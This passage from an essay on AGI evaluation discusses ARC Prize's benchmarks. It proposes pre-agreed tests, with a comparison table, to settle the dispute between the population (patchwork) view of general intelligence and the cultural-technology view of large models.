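ARC Prize did some of this. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also admitted that its prediction about efficiency had failed. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's next benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test invention. That is sensible, but harder benchmarks could keep following one another indefinitely unless someone also states what result would be enough.

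Both sides could agree in advance on the list of tasks, the pass mark, the budget and the number of attempts. They would also have to settle what counts as a member of the population and what counts as human input, and whether human input includes a proof-checking program that people wrote years earlier. An independent group could then choose the hidden tasks and publish the results, whichever side they favoured.

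Each side should also name the premise it would give up. Supporters of the patchwork hypothesis could agree that if one member, with the same budget, matches the population's range at every size, they will drop the claim that general intelligence will appear first in a population. Defenders of the cultural technology view could agree that if a model trained only on old text, after a thorough check for leaks, ranks a major later discovery among its first ten ideas, they will drop the claim that large models cannot innovate. Gopnik wants to see a system explore the external world by itself, but would still need to say whether a game on a server counts as part of that world. Evans, who is an author of leading papers on both sides, could help write the predictions for each.

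| Test | Population view predicts | Cultural technology view predicts | Main confound | Nearest so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add agents at a matched budget | Range of tasks keeps widening | Range levels off near what members can already do | A generally capable orchestrator | Comparisons on a few benchmarks |
| Cut off new human input | Knowledge keeps growing | A plateau or decline | Knowledge already in the weights | Liu's eight-life chains |
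| Train only on old text | A population gets further than one model | Summaries and links, but no major new ideas | Leaks from later text | talkie and TypewriterLM, with no discovery results |
| Use unfamiliar environments | Groups succeed where single agents fail | Poor results without human guidance | Training on similar games, and memory software | Single agents at up to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Remove people from an organisation | Agents reassign the work and recover | Routine work continues until conditions change | Lost experience, and physical or legal work | New AI-run businesses, all without a profit |
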